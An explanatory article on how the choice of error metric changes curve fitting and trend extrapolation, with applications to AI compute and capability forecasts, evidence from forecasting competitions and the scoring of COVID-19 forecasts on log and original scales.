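# How the Choice of Error Metric Changes Trend Extrapolations in AI Forecasting

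## What each error metric rewards

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to the past values of a quantity and extending it to predict future values. People who study artificial intelligence do this with the computing power used to train models, scores on tests of ability, and the length of the tasks that models can finish. No simple curve passes through every past observation, so forecasters choose the curve that minimises an error metric, which is a rule for combining the gaps between the curve and the observations into one number.

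Fitting the same data with different error metrics can produce different curves. These curves may nearly coincide over the observed period, since they all have to pass close to the same points, but they can diverge after the last point. If the quantity grows exponentially, a modest difference in the fitted yearly growth rate becomes a large difference between the forecasts within a few years.

In the AI cases, a model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A model's time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR, is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score.

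### The metrics

A point forecast is a single number for a future value, usually summarizing a range of possibilities, some more likely than others. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes point forecasting as predicting one statistic of the whole forecast distribution, such as the mean or the median. It calls the last known data point the forecast origin and the time after it the forecast horizon (unrelated to METR's time horizon). An extrapolation is a point forecast past the origin that assumes the fitted curve will continue to hold.

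Write $z$ for the forecast and $y$ for the outcome, both positive. The usual metrics are these:

| Metric | Penalty for one forecast | Average over many forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $(z-y)^2$ | MSE; its square root is RMSE |
| Absolute error | $\lvert z-y\rvert$ | MAE |
| Absolute percentage error | $\lvert z-y\rvert / y$ | MAPE |
| Squared log error | $(\log z-\log y)^2$ | mean squared log error |

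The log error is $\log z-\log y=\log(z/y)$, so it depends only on the ratio of the forecast $z$ to the outcome $y$. MSE and RMSE always rank forecasts in the same order, because taking a square root preserves order. RMSE is convenient because it is in the original units.

If the forecast is 150 and the outcome is 100, the squared error is 2,500, the absolute error 50, the percentage error 50% and the log error 0.405. If the forecast is 100 and the outcome is 150, the squared and absolute errors stay the same and the log error only changes sign, but the percentage error drops to 33%. Percentage error also breaks down when outcomes are close to zero, because it divides by the outcome. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize published work that applies MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1.

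Habit strongly influences which metric people use. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) counted 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that scored forecasts by an average error. Squared error appeared in 21, absolute error in 10 and percentage error in 8. The order was nearly reversed in three surveys of businesses published between 1995 and 2007, where 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage error and at most 10% used squared error.

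### Fitting, selection and evaluation

Forecasters use error metrics for fitting, selection and evaluation, and need not use the same metric for all three. Fitting sets a curve's parameters, such as the growth rate of an exponential, to minimize errors on past data. Selection decides between curves, such as an exponential and an S-shaped curve that levels off. Evaluation scores the forecast once outcomes are known. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023) calls the same mathematical object a "loss function" in fitting and a "scoring function" in evaluation, to keep the two uses distinct.

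Model selection goes wrong most easily when it uses the same data as the fit. Each curve has already been adjusted to those observations, so its remaining error understates the error to expect on new ones. Curves with more free parameters can adjust more closely, so the comparison favours them. Fissler and colleagues therefore want models compared by held-out error, meaning error on data that the fit did not use. For a time series, the natural held-out data are the later observations. A forecaster can fit up to some date and forecast everything after it, or move the date forward step by step, refitting and forecasting a fixed distance ahead each time. Either way, a series of a dozen points yields only a handful of held-out errors.

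Mixing metrics across the three uses can also bias a comparison. Hewamalage and colleagues report that some papers in well-regarded AI conferences and journals evaluate every model by MAE, although only the proposed model was fitted by minimising absolute error. The rival models were fitted by minimising squared error, which puts them at a disadvantage in the evaluation.

### The best forecast under each metric

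Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to each possible value of an outcome $Y$ and must report a single number $z$. A metric's target quantity is the feature of this distribution that minimises the expected error when reported as $z$. Gneiting's paper gives the target for several metrics. It is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. For absolute percentage error, it is the median of a different distribution, obtained by multiplying the probability of each outcome $y$ by $1/y$ and rescaling so that the total is 1.

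The result for squared error takes one line. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $Y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-Y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu)^2\big]+(z-\mu)^2 .$$

The cross term drops out because deviations from the mean average to zero. The first term on the right is the variance, which the forecaster cannot change, and the second is zero only at $z=\mu$.

For absolute error, imagine raising $z$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The error grows by $\delta$ for every outcome below $z$ and shrinks by $\delta$ for every outcome above it, so the expected error changes by

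$$\delta\,\big[P(Y<z)-P(Y>z)\big].$$

Raising the forecast $z$ reduces expected absolute error while more than half of the probability lies above $z$, and increases it once more than half lies below. The median therefore minimizes expected absolute error. How far outcomes lie above or below $z$ doesn't affect this argument, so one enormous value barely moves the median.

The forecast that minimizes expected percentage error is a weighted median, in which each outcome $y$ has weight $1/y$. Small outcomes count for more, so this median is at or below the ordinary one. A positive forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage, so a cautious forecaster errs low. Gneiting writes that the metric tends to support "severe underforecasts". *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2015) shows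 that choosing between forecasting methods by MAPE also systematically favors those whose predictions are too low.

Tofallis's alternative is the log of the ratio between prediction and outcome. Applying the proof for squared error to logarithms shows that the best value of $\log z$ is the mean of $\log Y$, so the target quantity is the geometric mean, $\exp(\mathbb{E}[\log Y])$. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) proves the general version, in which squared error after any one-to-one transformation $g$ has the target quantity $g^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[g(Y)])$. If the logarithms are distributed symmetrically around their centre, the geometric mean is also the median. *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (R-bloggers, 2014) makes this assumption when it treats a forecast converted back from the log scale as a median. It also gives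 a correction for anyone who needs the mean, which is higher than the median by an amount that grows with the spread.

How badly can a mismatch go? Gneiting simulated a volatile asset whose daily value averages 1, with many days near zero and occasional large spikes. He gave it three forecasters. A statistician knows the process that generates the data and reports the true mean for each day. An optimist says 5 every day, a pessimist 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts the average errors came out as follows, with one extra metric that divides the absolute error by the forecast instead of the outcome:

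| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error (as a fraction) | Absolute error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician ranks first only on squared error. The pessimist, who knows nothing, narrowly beats her on absolute error and easily beats her on percentage error, and the optimist wins in the last column. She loses on the other metrics because she reports a mean, which those metrics don't reward. Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster who shares her knowledge but is told the metric in advance. On absolute error, this forecaster reports 0.455 times the mean and scores 0.86, better than the other three. On percentage error, the optimal strategy is to forecast almost zero every day, which is absurd because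 every forecast is then 100% wrong, for an average error of 1.00.

The simulated asset is far more skewed than most quantities people extrapolate, so the table shows a possible effect but gives little indication of how common it is. The mean and the median coincide in a symmetric distribution, and *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* names symmetry as the condition under which the best forecasts for MAE and MSE agree. An older paper, *Forecasting and loss functions*, from the *International Journal of Forecasting*, argues that matching the fitting metric to the evaluation metric is impractical because the same forecast serves many users, and that there is little evidence that matching would change how methods compare. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* tested the effect of the metric on a large scale and found only small discrepancies between error measures.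 Both papers are consistent with the theory, which predicts a large effect only where distributions are skewed or where models target different summaries of the distribution. But they are a reason not to assume that a disagreement must come from the metric.

Gneiting advises that before any forecasting starts, forecasters should either announce the metric or name the target quantity and then use a metric that fits it. Many published extrapolations specify neither the metric nor the target quantity, so a reader cannot tell whether "the trend" is meant as a mean or a median.

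### The same five growth factors under four metrics

Skew arises in forecasts of growth. Suppose a forecaster believes that a quantity is equally likely to grow next year by a factor of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 12. She has to give one number.

Under squared error she should give the mean, $26/5=5.2$. Under absolute error she should give the median, 4. Under squared log error she should give the geometric mean, the fifth root of $2\times3\times4\times5\times12=1{,}440$, which is about 4.28. Under percentage error she should give the weighted median, with the factors weighted by 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/12. The factor of 2 has 36.6% of the total weight and the factor of 3 has 24.4%, so the running total passes one half at 3, the weighted median. The factor of 12 has 6% of the weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting.

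Here is the expected error of each candidate under each metric, together with the total growth if she applies the same factor five years running:

| Factor | Mean squared error | Mean squared log error | MAE | MAPE | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 12.56 | 0.397 | 2.72 | 64.8% | 3,802 |
| 4.28 | 13.40 | 0.359 | 2.46 | 48.5% | 1,440 |
| 4 | 14.00 | 0.364 | 2.40 | 44.0% | 1,024 |
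| 3 | 17.40 | 0.486 | 2.60 | 38.0% | 243 |

The four forecasts for next year range from 3 to 5.2. After five years they range from 243 to 3,802, a 16-fold spread. The forecaster's beliefs are the same in all four cases, and each forecast is the best possible answer to the same five numbers under its own error metric.

*Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) describes how, for skewed outcomes, a model fitted by absolute error and one fitted by squared error swap ranks depending on the metric used to score them. The table also shows this reversal, since a forecast of 4 has a lower absolute error than a forecast of 5.2 (2.40 against 2.72) but a higher squared error (14.00 against 12.56).

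For short series, it is just as important that two growth rates can score almost the same yet give very different extrapolations. Measured by squared log error, a rate of 4 is only about 1% worse than 4.28, a difference that no realistic number of observations could establish. Compounded over five years, 4.28 gives 41% more growth than 4.

The last column compounds the best factor for one year, as people do when they extrapolate, but the result is not always the best forecast for the fifth year. If the years are independent draws, means multiply exactly, so 3,802 is the mean of the five-year growth and 1,440 is its geometric mean. Medians do not multiply this way. Of the 3,125 possible sequences of five yearly factors, 1,543 end below 1,440 and another 120 end exactly on it, so 1,440 is also the median. A forecaster scored by absolute error on the five-year outcome should therefore forecast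 1,440, although the best yearly factor under absolute error compounds to only 1,024. The best forecast depends on how far ahead the error is measured, and changing that distance can change the forecast as much as changing the metric.

### Large observations on the original scale

The error metric determines which single number from a distribution is the best forecast. When a forecaster fits a curve to a whole series, the metric also determines how much each observation affects the fit.

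Let $e=(z-y)/y$ be the relative error, so that a forecast 10% too high has $e=0.1$. Then

$$\log z-\log y=\log(1+e)=e-\tfrac{1}{2}e^2+\dots$$

For small errors the later terms hardly matter, and the log error is about equal to the relative error: a 10% overshoot has a log error of 0.095. On the original scale, meanwhile, the gap is $z-y=ye$. Squaring gives

$$(z-y)^2=y^2e^2\approx y^2(\log z-\log y)^2 .$$

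Squared error in original units is therefore roughly squared log error with each observation weighted by $y^2$. The weights are nearly equal in a series that hardly grows, so the choice of scale makes little difference there, but in a series that doubles every year, each observation has four times the weight of one from a year earlier.

Suppose ten yearly values double from 1 to 512, and a fitted curve runs 10% too high throughout. The relative error, which is what most people care about, is the same at every point. Yet the last observation accounts for 75% of the total squared error, and the first five together for less than 0.1%. With absolute error, the weights are $y$ instead of $y^2$, and the last observation still accounts for half. On the log scale, each observation accounts for a tenth. A forecaster who minimises squared error on the original scale in effect ignores the first half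 of the record and fits the curve to the last two or three points, so the extrapolation starts from the last point even if it is a fluke.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the noise. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) states that RMSE is useful only where the expected squared error is the same for every observation, which is generally not true of data that span several orders of magnitude. Tofallis simulated noise that multiplies the true value, so that scatter grows with size, and found the log ratio far better than MAPE at selecting the right model. But noise does not always grow with size. If an instrument is off by up to 5 units whatever it measures, a true value of 10 can be recorded as anything from 5 to 15, a threefold range, while a true value of 1,000 is recorded almost exactly. The log scale would then give the worst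 measurements as much influence as the best, and squared error in the original units would be the sensible choice.

Moving to the log scale does two things at once: it evens out the weights, and it changes the target quantity from the mean to the geometric mean. A forecaster may want the first without the second. Gneiting discusses a metric that allows this, known as QLIKE:

$$\frac{y}{z}-\log\frac{y}{z}-1 .$$

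QLIKE depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so it penalizes equal relative misses equally in 2015 and 2025. Apart from terms without the forecast $z$, its expected value is $\mu/z+\log z$, where $\mu$ is the mean outcome, and this is smallest at $z=\mu$. For the five growth factors, the best forecast is therefore 5.2, the same as under squared error. Tyralis and Papacharalampous warn that two metrics with the same target quantity can still rank models differently in practice. This can happen with squared error and QLIKE because, although both target the mean, squared error on a fast-growing series depends almost entirely on the final values, while QLIKE takes the whole series into account.

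### A break in the trend

A structural break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series. Hewamalage and colleagues list breaks, outliers and very short histories among the features that make time series harder to forecast than other data. Series used in AI forecasting can easily have all three.

The same growth factors can also be read as a record of five years. Growth was by factors of 2, 3, 4 and 5, in some order, in the first four years, and by a factor of 12 in the year just ended. Before that last year, the mean and the median were both 3.5, so the same forecast minimized both squared error and absolute error. Now the mean is 5.2 and the median is 4.

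The 12 could be the start of a faster regime, a single jump in level after which the old growth resumes from a higher base, or a measurement error. Only the first would justify raising the forecast growth rate much. The median hardly responds to the 12 and would be the same if the value were 120, so minimizing absolute error treats the first observation after a break as an outlier. The mean responds immediately, and would have risen to 26.8 with a value of 120.

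Suppose first that the break is real and that every later year also brings a factor of 12. The single growth factor that best fits the whole record then moves like this:

| Years at the new rate | Squared error | Squared log error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.31 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.28 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 7.14 | 5.75 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 8.22 | 6.77 | 12 | 4 |

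The mean responds first but reaches only 8.22 after five years, because the four old observations still lower it. The median lags for years, then jumps all the way to the new level once the new observations outnumber the old. Percentage error works very poorly here because it weights small outcomes so heavily that the factor that minimizes it does not reach 12 until the sixteenth year.

Now suppose the growth rate of 12 was a fluke and the next four years bring 2, 3, 4 and 5 again. The median stays at 4, but the mean falls only to 4.44, which compounds to about 1,730 over five years. Without the 12, the mean would be 3.5, which compounds to 525, so the outlier still more than triples the extrapolation four years later.

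Huber loss is a compromise that squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size, but the forecaster still has to choose where "large" begins, and so how much weight to give the jump. That choice has to rest on information from outside the series, such as whether a new method arrived in the year of the jump. A forecaster who is sure of the break can drop everything before it and fit only what came after. Just after the break, that leaves a single observation, so all four metrics give the same annual growth factor of 12, which compounds to 248,832 over five years.

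## Forecasting competitions: how often the metric changes the winner

In theory, two error metrics can favour different forecasts, and forecasting competitions provide some evidence of how often they do so on real data. The organisers collect many time series, hold back the last observations of each, and compare them with each method's forecasts. They can then rank the methods under several metrics and see whether the order changes.

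### The M-competition

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported on what became known as the M-competition. It used 1,001 series on firms, industries, national economies and populations, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. Experts applied 24 extrapolation methods to forecast six years, eight quarters or eighteen months ahead from each series' past values. They ran 21 of the methods on every series and, to save time, the other three on a sample of 111. One of those three was the Box-Jenkins method, in which an analyst studies each series and picks a model for it, which took more than an hour per series.

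Makridakis and colleagues scored the forecasts with five metrics: MSE, MAPE, the median absolute percentage error, each method's average rank across the series, and how often one method beat another. The methods' performance differed, "sometimes considerably", depending on the metric.

The ranking of Bayesian forecasting, which updates its estimates of a series' level and growth with each new observation, depended on the metric. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* that the statistician Arnold Zellner declared it the most accurate method in the competition because it had the lowest RMSE. But when Makridakis and colleagues broke the results down by type of data, using percentage errors, medians and ranks, it looked ordinary. On yearly data it did about as well as single exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values that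 ignores trends. On monthly data, a seasonally adjusted version of single exponential smoothing did better.

The ranking by MSE could also change with the sample of series. The method Automatic AEP, for example, had one of the best MSEs on all 1,001 series and one of the worst on the sample of 111, while its results on the other four metrics were more consistent. Makridakis and colleagues checked this by scoring one method, Holt-Winters smoothing, on nine separate samples. MSE varied more from sample to sample than MAPE did, and the metrics based on ranks and on counting wins varied least.

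The type of data could also change the winner. By MAPE, Lewandowski's method beat Parzen's on data about firms (13.7% against 18.4%) but lost to it on macroeconomic data (18.2% against 11.2%). The overall winner under any metric therefore depends on the mix of series the organisers collected. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, later criticised the competition for combining monthly, quarterly and annual errors in some of its analyses.

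### A few large series decide the squared error

Squared error is unstable across samples because it depends on the units of the data. If a company reports its sales in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, its squared errors grow by a factor of a million, although the forecasts are no worse. Averaging squared errors over many series therefore gives most of the weight to the series with the largest numbers.

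Chris Chatfield re-examined the M-competition in 1988 and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings. Armstrong and Collopy, who report his figures, say the other 996 had little effect. *Forecasting and loss functions*, which Makridakis co-wrote, also attributes good MSE performance in the competition solely to the scale of a small number of series.

When methods are ranked by total squared error, one that is far better on almost every series can lose to one that is very slightly better on a few large ones. Suppose a method misses by 10 units on each of 996 series and by 1,000 units on each of five large series. The five large series contribute 5,000,000 to the total squared error, and the other 996 contribute 99,600, or 2% of the total. Halving every error on the 996 series would cut the total by 74,700, while cutting the errors on the five large series by just 1% would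 cut it by 99,500.

Zellner's result is thus weak evidence that the Bayesian method would do well on a typical series. The choice of metric behind it also reflected common practice. In a 1982 survey of 145 forecasting experts, practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other metric for comparing methods, and academics preferred it even more strongly. Ahlburg cited that survey in *A Commentary on Error Measures* (1992) when he wrote that the choice of metric might be a matter of personal taste.

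### Errors relative to a naive forecast

Percentage errors remove the units, but some series are still much harder to forecast than others because they change more. Armstrong and Collopy proposed dividing each error by the error of a random walk forecast, also called the naive forecast, which simply repeats the last observed value. Their relative absolute error (RAE) is

$$\mathrm{RAE}=\frac{|F-A|}{|L-A|},$$

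where $F$ is the method's forecast, $L$ the last observed value and $A$ the outcome. An RAE below 1 means that the method beat the assumption of no change. The median relative absolute error (MdRAE) is the median of these ratios over all the series in a comparison.

In the table below, the first series is Armstrong and Collopy's own example and the other four are invented.

| Series | Forecast | Last value | Outcome | RAE |
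|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 105 | 115 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 2,300 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 100/400 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 48 | 50 | 60 | 12/10 = 1.20 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 0.3/1.5 = 0.20 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 30.1 | 0.9/0.1 = 9.00 |

The ratios, in order of size, are 0.20, 0.25, 0.50, 1.20 and 9.00, so the MdRAE is 0.50. On the middle series, the method's error is half that of the naive forecast. The mean ratio is 2.23, which would make the method look worse than the naive forecast, entirely because the fifth series barely moved. Squared error has the opposite weakness here, since the second series accounts for 98% of the total.

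The denominator of the RAE can be close to zero, as in the fifth series, or exactly zero. Armstrong and Collopy therefore replaced ratios above 10 with 10 and ratios below 0.01 with 0.01, which affected 2% to 4% of their forecasts for a single date. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* argues that the metrics used in the competitions can be infinite or undefined in common situations. It proposes a scaled error instead, which divides each forecast error by the naive forecast's average absolute error over the data used for fitting. The average of the absolute scaled errors is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). Its denominator is zero only if the series never changed in that data.

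Both approaches are hard to interpret for a quantity that grows exponentially. For example, a series might double every year from 1 to 512, and a forecast for the following year might be 10% below the outcome of 1,024. The naive forecast of 512 is 50% below the outcome, so the RAE is 0.2, which looks impressive. But the average yearly change over the fitted period was only about 57, so the scaled error is 1.8, which looks poor.

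### How Armstrong and Collopy judged the metrics

Armstrong and Collopy drew 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition and split each group into five samples. They ranked 11 methods on the annual samples and 13 on the quarterly ones, using six metrics: RMSE, MAPE, the median absolute percentage error, the MdRAE, the geometric mean of the RAE, and "Percent Better", the share of series on which a method beats the naive forecast.

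They compared the metrics on five criteria. A metric was reliable if it ranked the methods similarly on different samples. It had construct validity if its ranking agreed with those of the other metrics, as it should if all of them measure accuracy. They used their own judgement to rate the metrics on the other three criteria: protection against outliers, sensitivity to small changes in a model, and relevance to decisions.

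They measured agreement between rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. The middle column below shows how many annual series each metric would need to match the statistical significance of Percent Better on 18 series. The consensus in the last column is the average of the six rankings on the full set of series.

| Metric | Average correlation between samples | Series needed | Average correlation with the consensus |
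|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.20 | 170 | 0.62 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 | 55 | 0.89 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean RAE | 0.53 | 18 | 0.89 |
| MdRAE | 0.58 | 19 | 0.88 |
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 18 | 0.69 |

RMSE was the least reliable metric. For forecasts eight quarters ahead, its rankings in different samples had an average correlation of −0.13, so a good ranking in one sample did not predict a good ranking in the next. Armstrong and Collopy concluded that nobody should use RMSE to compare accuracy across series.

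RMSE's low correlation with the consensus is weaker evidence against it. Three of the six metrics compare a method with the naive forecast and two more use percentage errors, so the consensus favours these two approaches by construction. RMSE is the only one of the six that squares errors. Its rankings may differ partly because it rewards forecasts of the mean, and averaging the other metrics' rankings cannot show that this is a mistake.

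Armstrong and Collopy recommended the median relative absolute error (MdRAE) for selecting a method from few series. It was about as reliable and valid as the geometric mean of the relative absolute error and gave better protection against outliers. Percent Better was more reliable still, but it ignores the size of the errors. Medians respond little to small improvements, which makes them poor for tuning a model, but this matters less when choosing between methods. With more series, they preferred the median absolute percentage error, because reliability is less of a problem and this measure is closer to what decision-makers need.

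On one set of 18 annual series, the rankings of methods by different metrics had an average correlation of only 0.34. The correlation between RMSE and the MdRAE was −0.31, so methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. With all 90 series, the average rose to 0.68 and the correlation between RMSE and the MdRAE to 0.79. Armstrong and Collopy took this as a sign that the metrics measure the same thing and that much of their disagreement in small samples is noise.

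In Armstrong and Collopy's figures for annual forecasts one year ahead, switching the metric changed the ranking of methods more than switching the series did. Rankings from different samples of series, scored with the same metric, had an average correlation of 0.61 over the six metrics. When the metric changed and the 18 series stayed the same, the average correlation was 0.34, although that figure comes from a single sample. They compared whole rankings and did not count how often first place changed.

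### One forecast under several metrics

The M4 competition, a successor with 100,000 series, combined MASE and a symmetric percentage error into one score. The symmetric percentage error divides the gap between forecast and outcome by the average of the two. Each entrant submitted one point forecast per date, and the competition scored it on both metrics.

In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on M4, Kolassa (2020) objects to evaluating the same point forecasts with several metrics. Each metric has its own target quantity, so a single number generally cannot be the best forecast under all of them. If entrants submitted whole probability distributions, the organisers could calculate the best point forecast for each metric.

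In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues found small discrepancies between metrics, which is consistent with Kolassa's argument. They compared methods by their average rank over many series, and metrics agreed most closely within each family (percentage, relative and scaled errors). Kolassa's argument is about the best possible forecast for a given distribution, whereas a competition compares the methods people entered. A method that follows the data much more closely than another can beat it under every metric, even if it isn't optimal under any of them.

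The metric used for fitting also seems to matter little in this kind of data. *Exponential smoothing* (Makridakis, 1991) fitted three smoothing methods to the 1,001 series with various loss functions and found that, in the great majority of cases, the choice did not affect the accuracy of later forecasts. This evidence may not carry over to long-run curves. Smoothing methods start their forecasts from a weighted average that favours recent observations, which limits how far a different loss function can move them. An exponential curve fitted to a whole history does not start its forecasts from such an average.

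### A single short series

The agreement that Koutsandreas and colleagues found applies to averages over many series, but many forecasters have only one series of 10 to 20 points. Averages can hide frequent disagreement on individual series. Suppose method A beats method B on 600 of 1,000 series under each of two metrics. A is then better overall under both metrics, but it might win under both on only 450 series and under just one on another 300 (150 for each metric). A forecaster with one of these 1,000 series would then have a 30% chance that the choice of metric changes the winner.

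Some of the competition debate is irrelevant when there is only one series. Large series can't outweigh small ones, and scaled errors rank methods exactly as MAE does because they divide every method's MAE by the same number. For a single forecast date, squared, absolute, percentage and relative errors all rank the forecast closest to the outcome first. Log error can rank two forecasts differently when one is too high and the other too low. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 60 has a smaller absolute error than a forecast of 145 but a larger log error.

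When a test covers several dates, different metrics can give the most weight to different misses. Suppose a forecaster fits two curves to ten observations and tests them on the next five, which are 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Curve A misses the first four of these by 30% and the last by 5%. Curve B misses the first four by 5% and the last by 20%.

| Curve | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
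| A | 129 | 106 | 25% |
| B | 145 | 79 | 8% |

Curve A has the lower RMSE, while B has the lower MAE and MAPE. Without the final observation, B has the lower error on all three metrics. A could still be a reasonable choice for extrapolation, because it is closer at the most recent date and B may be drifting away from the data. A competition could test both curves on hundreds of other series, but this comparison uses only five errors.

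Armstrong and Collopy's evidence came only from economic and demographic data. They also warned that their conclusions might not apply to a single series, where they thought the metric should depend on the decision the forecast supports. Armstrong gives an example of why the decision matters. In 1884 a US Army sergeant named Finley made 934 tornado forecasts, of which 917 were correct. Always forecasting no tornado would have been correct 920 times, but it would have missed all 14 tornadoes, 11 of which Finley predicted.

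Armstrong also suggests two ways to find more test data. One is to use similar series, such as car sales in other countries when forecasting car sales at home. The other is backcasting, which fits a model to recent data and "forecasts" earlier values. He recommends backcasting mainly for models with causal variables whose data cover only recent years. In the economist Henri Theil's test on agriculture, forestry and fishing, RMSE over eight years was 12.5 for backcasts and 11.0 for forecasts. Backcasting is less useful when growth has recently changed, because a curve can fit the earlier years poorly and still describe the current trend well.

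## Epidemic forecasts scored on the original and the log scale

Infection counts can rise tenfold within a few months and then fall again, which the economic series in the forecasting competitions rarely do, so the choice between the original scale and the log scale matters more for infection counts. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) scored the same COVID-19 forecasts on both scales and compared the results.

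The data came from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected many teams' weekly forecasts of reported cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. The analysis used forecasts from the seven models with the most complete records, submitted between March 2021 and December 2022, and the outcomes spanned 92 weeks in 32 locations. The seven included the Hub's own ensemble, which combines the teams' submissions, and a simple baseline.

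Bosse and colleagues dropped about 13% of the observations as reporting anomalies. They also removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, fewer than 0.2% of any model's total, because these influenced the averages too much. They note that an ordinary evaluation should usually keep such forecasts. The cleaning makes the effect of the scale easier to see, but it probably makes the average scores look steadier than they would be in practice.

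### The weighted interval score

The Hub asked for more than a single number. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. A 25% quantile of 800 cases, for example, means that the forecaster gives a 25% chance to 800 cases or fewer. Johannes Bracher and colleagues explain how to score forecasts of this kind in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), using the weighted interval score (WIS). For an outcome $y$ and $K$ quantiles $q_\tau$, it is

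$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau}2\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y\le q_\tau]-\tau\big)\,(q_\tau-y),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y\le q_\tau]$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

For the median, $\tau=0.5$, the term in the sum is the absolute error $|q-y|$. For the 75% quantile, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the quantile adds 1.5 to the term, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.5. Because of this difference, a forecaster does best by placing the quantile where the outcome will exceed it a quarter of the time. The WIS is therefore a version of absolute error for forecasts that include uncertainty.

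Here are two invented forecasts with the same median and three quantiles each:

| Forecast | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | WIS if the outcome is 1,000 | WIS if the outcome is 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 800 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 83 | 383 |
| Narrow | 950 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 17 | 483 |

These forecasts have the same absolute error of the median. The narrow forecast gets a better WIS than a wider one when it is right and a worse WIS when it is wrong. The WIS is the sum of penalties for the forecast's spread, overprediction and underprediction.

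Because some counts were zero, Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every quantile and outcome before taking logarithms. They then computed the WIS on the log scale. The order matters because taking the logarithm of a finished score rewards overconfidence. In their simulation, where the true spread was 1, forecasters got the best expected result that way by reporting a spread of 0.9.

Taking logarithms of the forecasts first does not cause this problem. Logarithms preserve order, so the 25% quantile of the counts becomes the 25% quantile of the log counts, and an honest forecaster would submit the same quantiles under either score. With the WIS, the log scale changes only how much weight each miss gets, so any change in the ranking of models comes from that weighting. Under squared error, the best forecast itself depends on the scale.

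### Errors in the growth rate

Suppose one model forecasts 500 cases, another forecasts 2,000, and the outcome is 1,000. The absolute errors are 500 and 1,000, so the low forecast looks twice as good. The log errors have the same size, $\log 2\approx0.69$, because both forecasts are wrong by a factor of two.

The main argument that Bosse and colleagues make for the log scale is that an epidemic forecast is largely a forecast of growth. If the two models made their forecasts two weeks earlier, when there were 250 cases, the true count then doubled each week. The low forecast assumed growth by a factor of 1.41 a week and the high one by a factor of 2.83. Expressed as continuous growth rates, the truth was 0.69 a week and the forecasts were 0.35 and 1.04, so each model was wrong by 0.35. In general, if a forecast made $t$ weeks ahead assumes an average growth rate $\hat r$ and the true rate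 is $r$, then

$$|\log \hat y-\log y| = t\,|\hat r-r| .$$

On the original scale, by contrast, underestimating the growth rate by $\epsilon$ gives a smaller error than overestimating it by $\epsilon$. The ratio of the smaller error to the larger is $e^{-\epsilon t}$, which shrinks at longer horizons. In the example it is one half at two weeks. If the weekly doubling continued for four weeks, the outcome would be 4,000 and the forecasts 1,000 and 16,000. The absolute errors would then be 3,000 and 12,000, a ratio of one quarter. A model that always underestimates growth will therefore score better than one that always overestimates it by the same amount.

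Their second argument for the log scale is that forecast errors tend to grow roughly in proportion to the count. Bosse and colleagues checked this by relating the WIS on the original scale to the median forecast $m$, in the form

$$\mathrm{WIS}\approx c\,m^{\beta}.$$

A $\beta$ of 1 would mean that errors are proportional to the count, which favours a log transformation. A $\beta$ of 0.5 would favour a square root, and a $\beta$ of 0 would require no transformation. The estimates ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 across cases, deaths and the four forecast distances. At two weeks, $\beta$ for cases was 0.877, so errors were about 7.5 times as large when there were ten times as many cases.

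When the median forecast rises from 10 cases to 100,000, the expected score increases by a factor of about 3,200 on the original scale and by a factor of more than 10 with square roots, but falls by about half with logarithms. Logarithms therefore overcorrect slightly, but the data still support the log scale over the other two. These estimates describe only the size of forecast errors, not their consequences.

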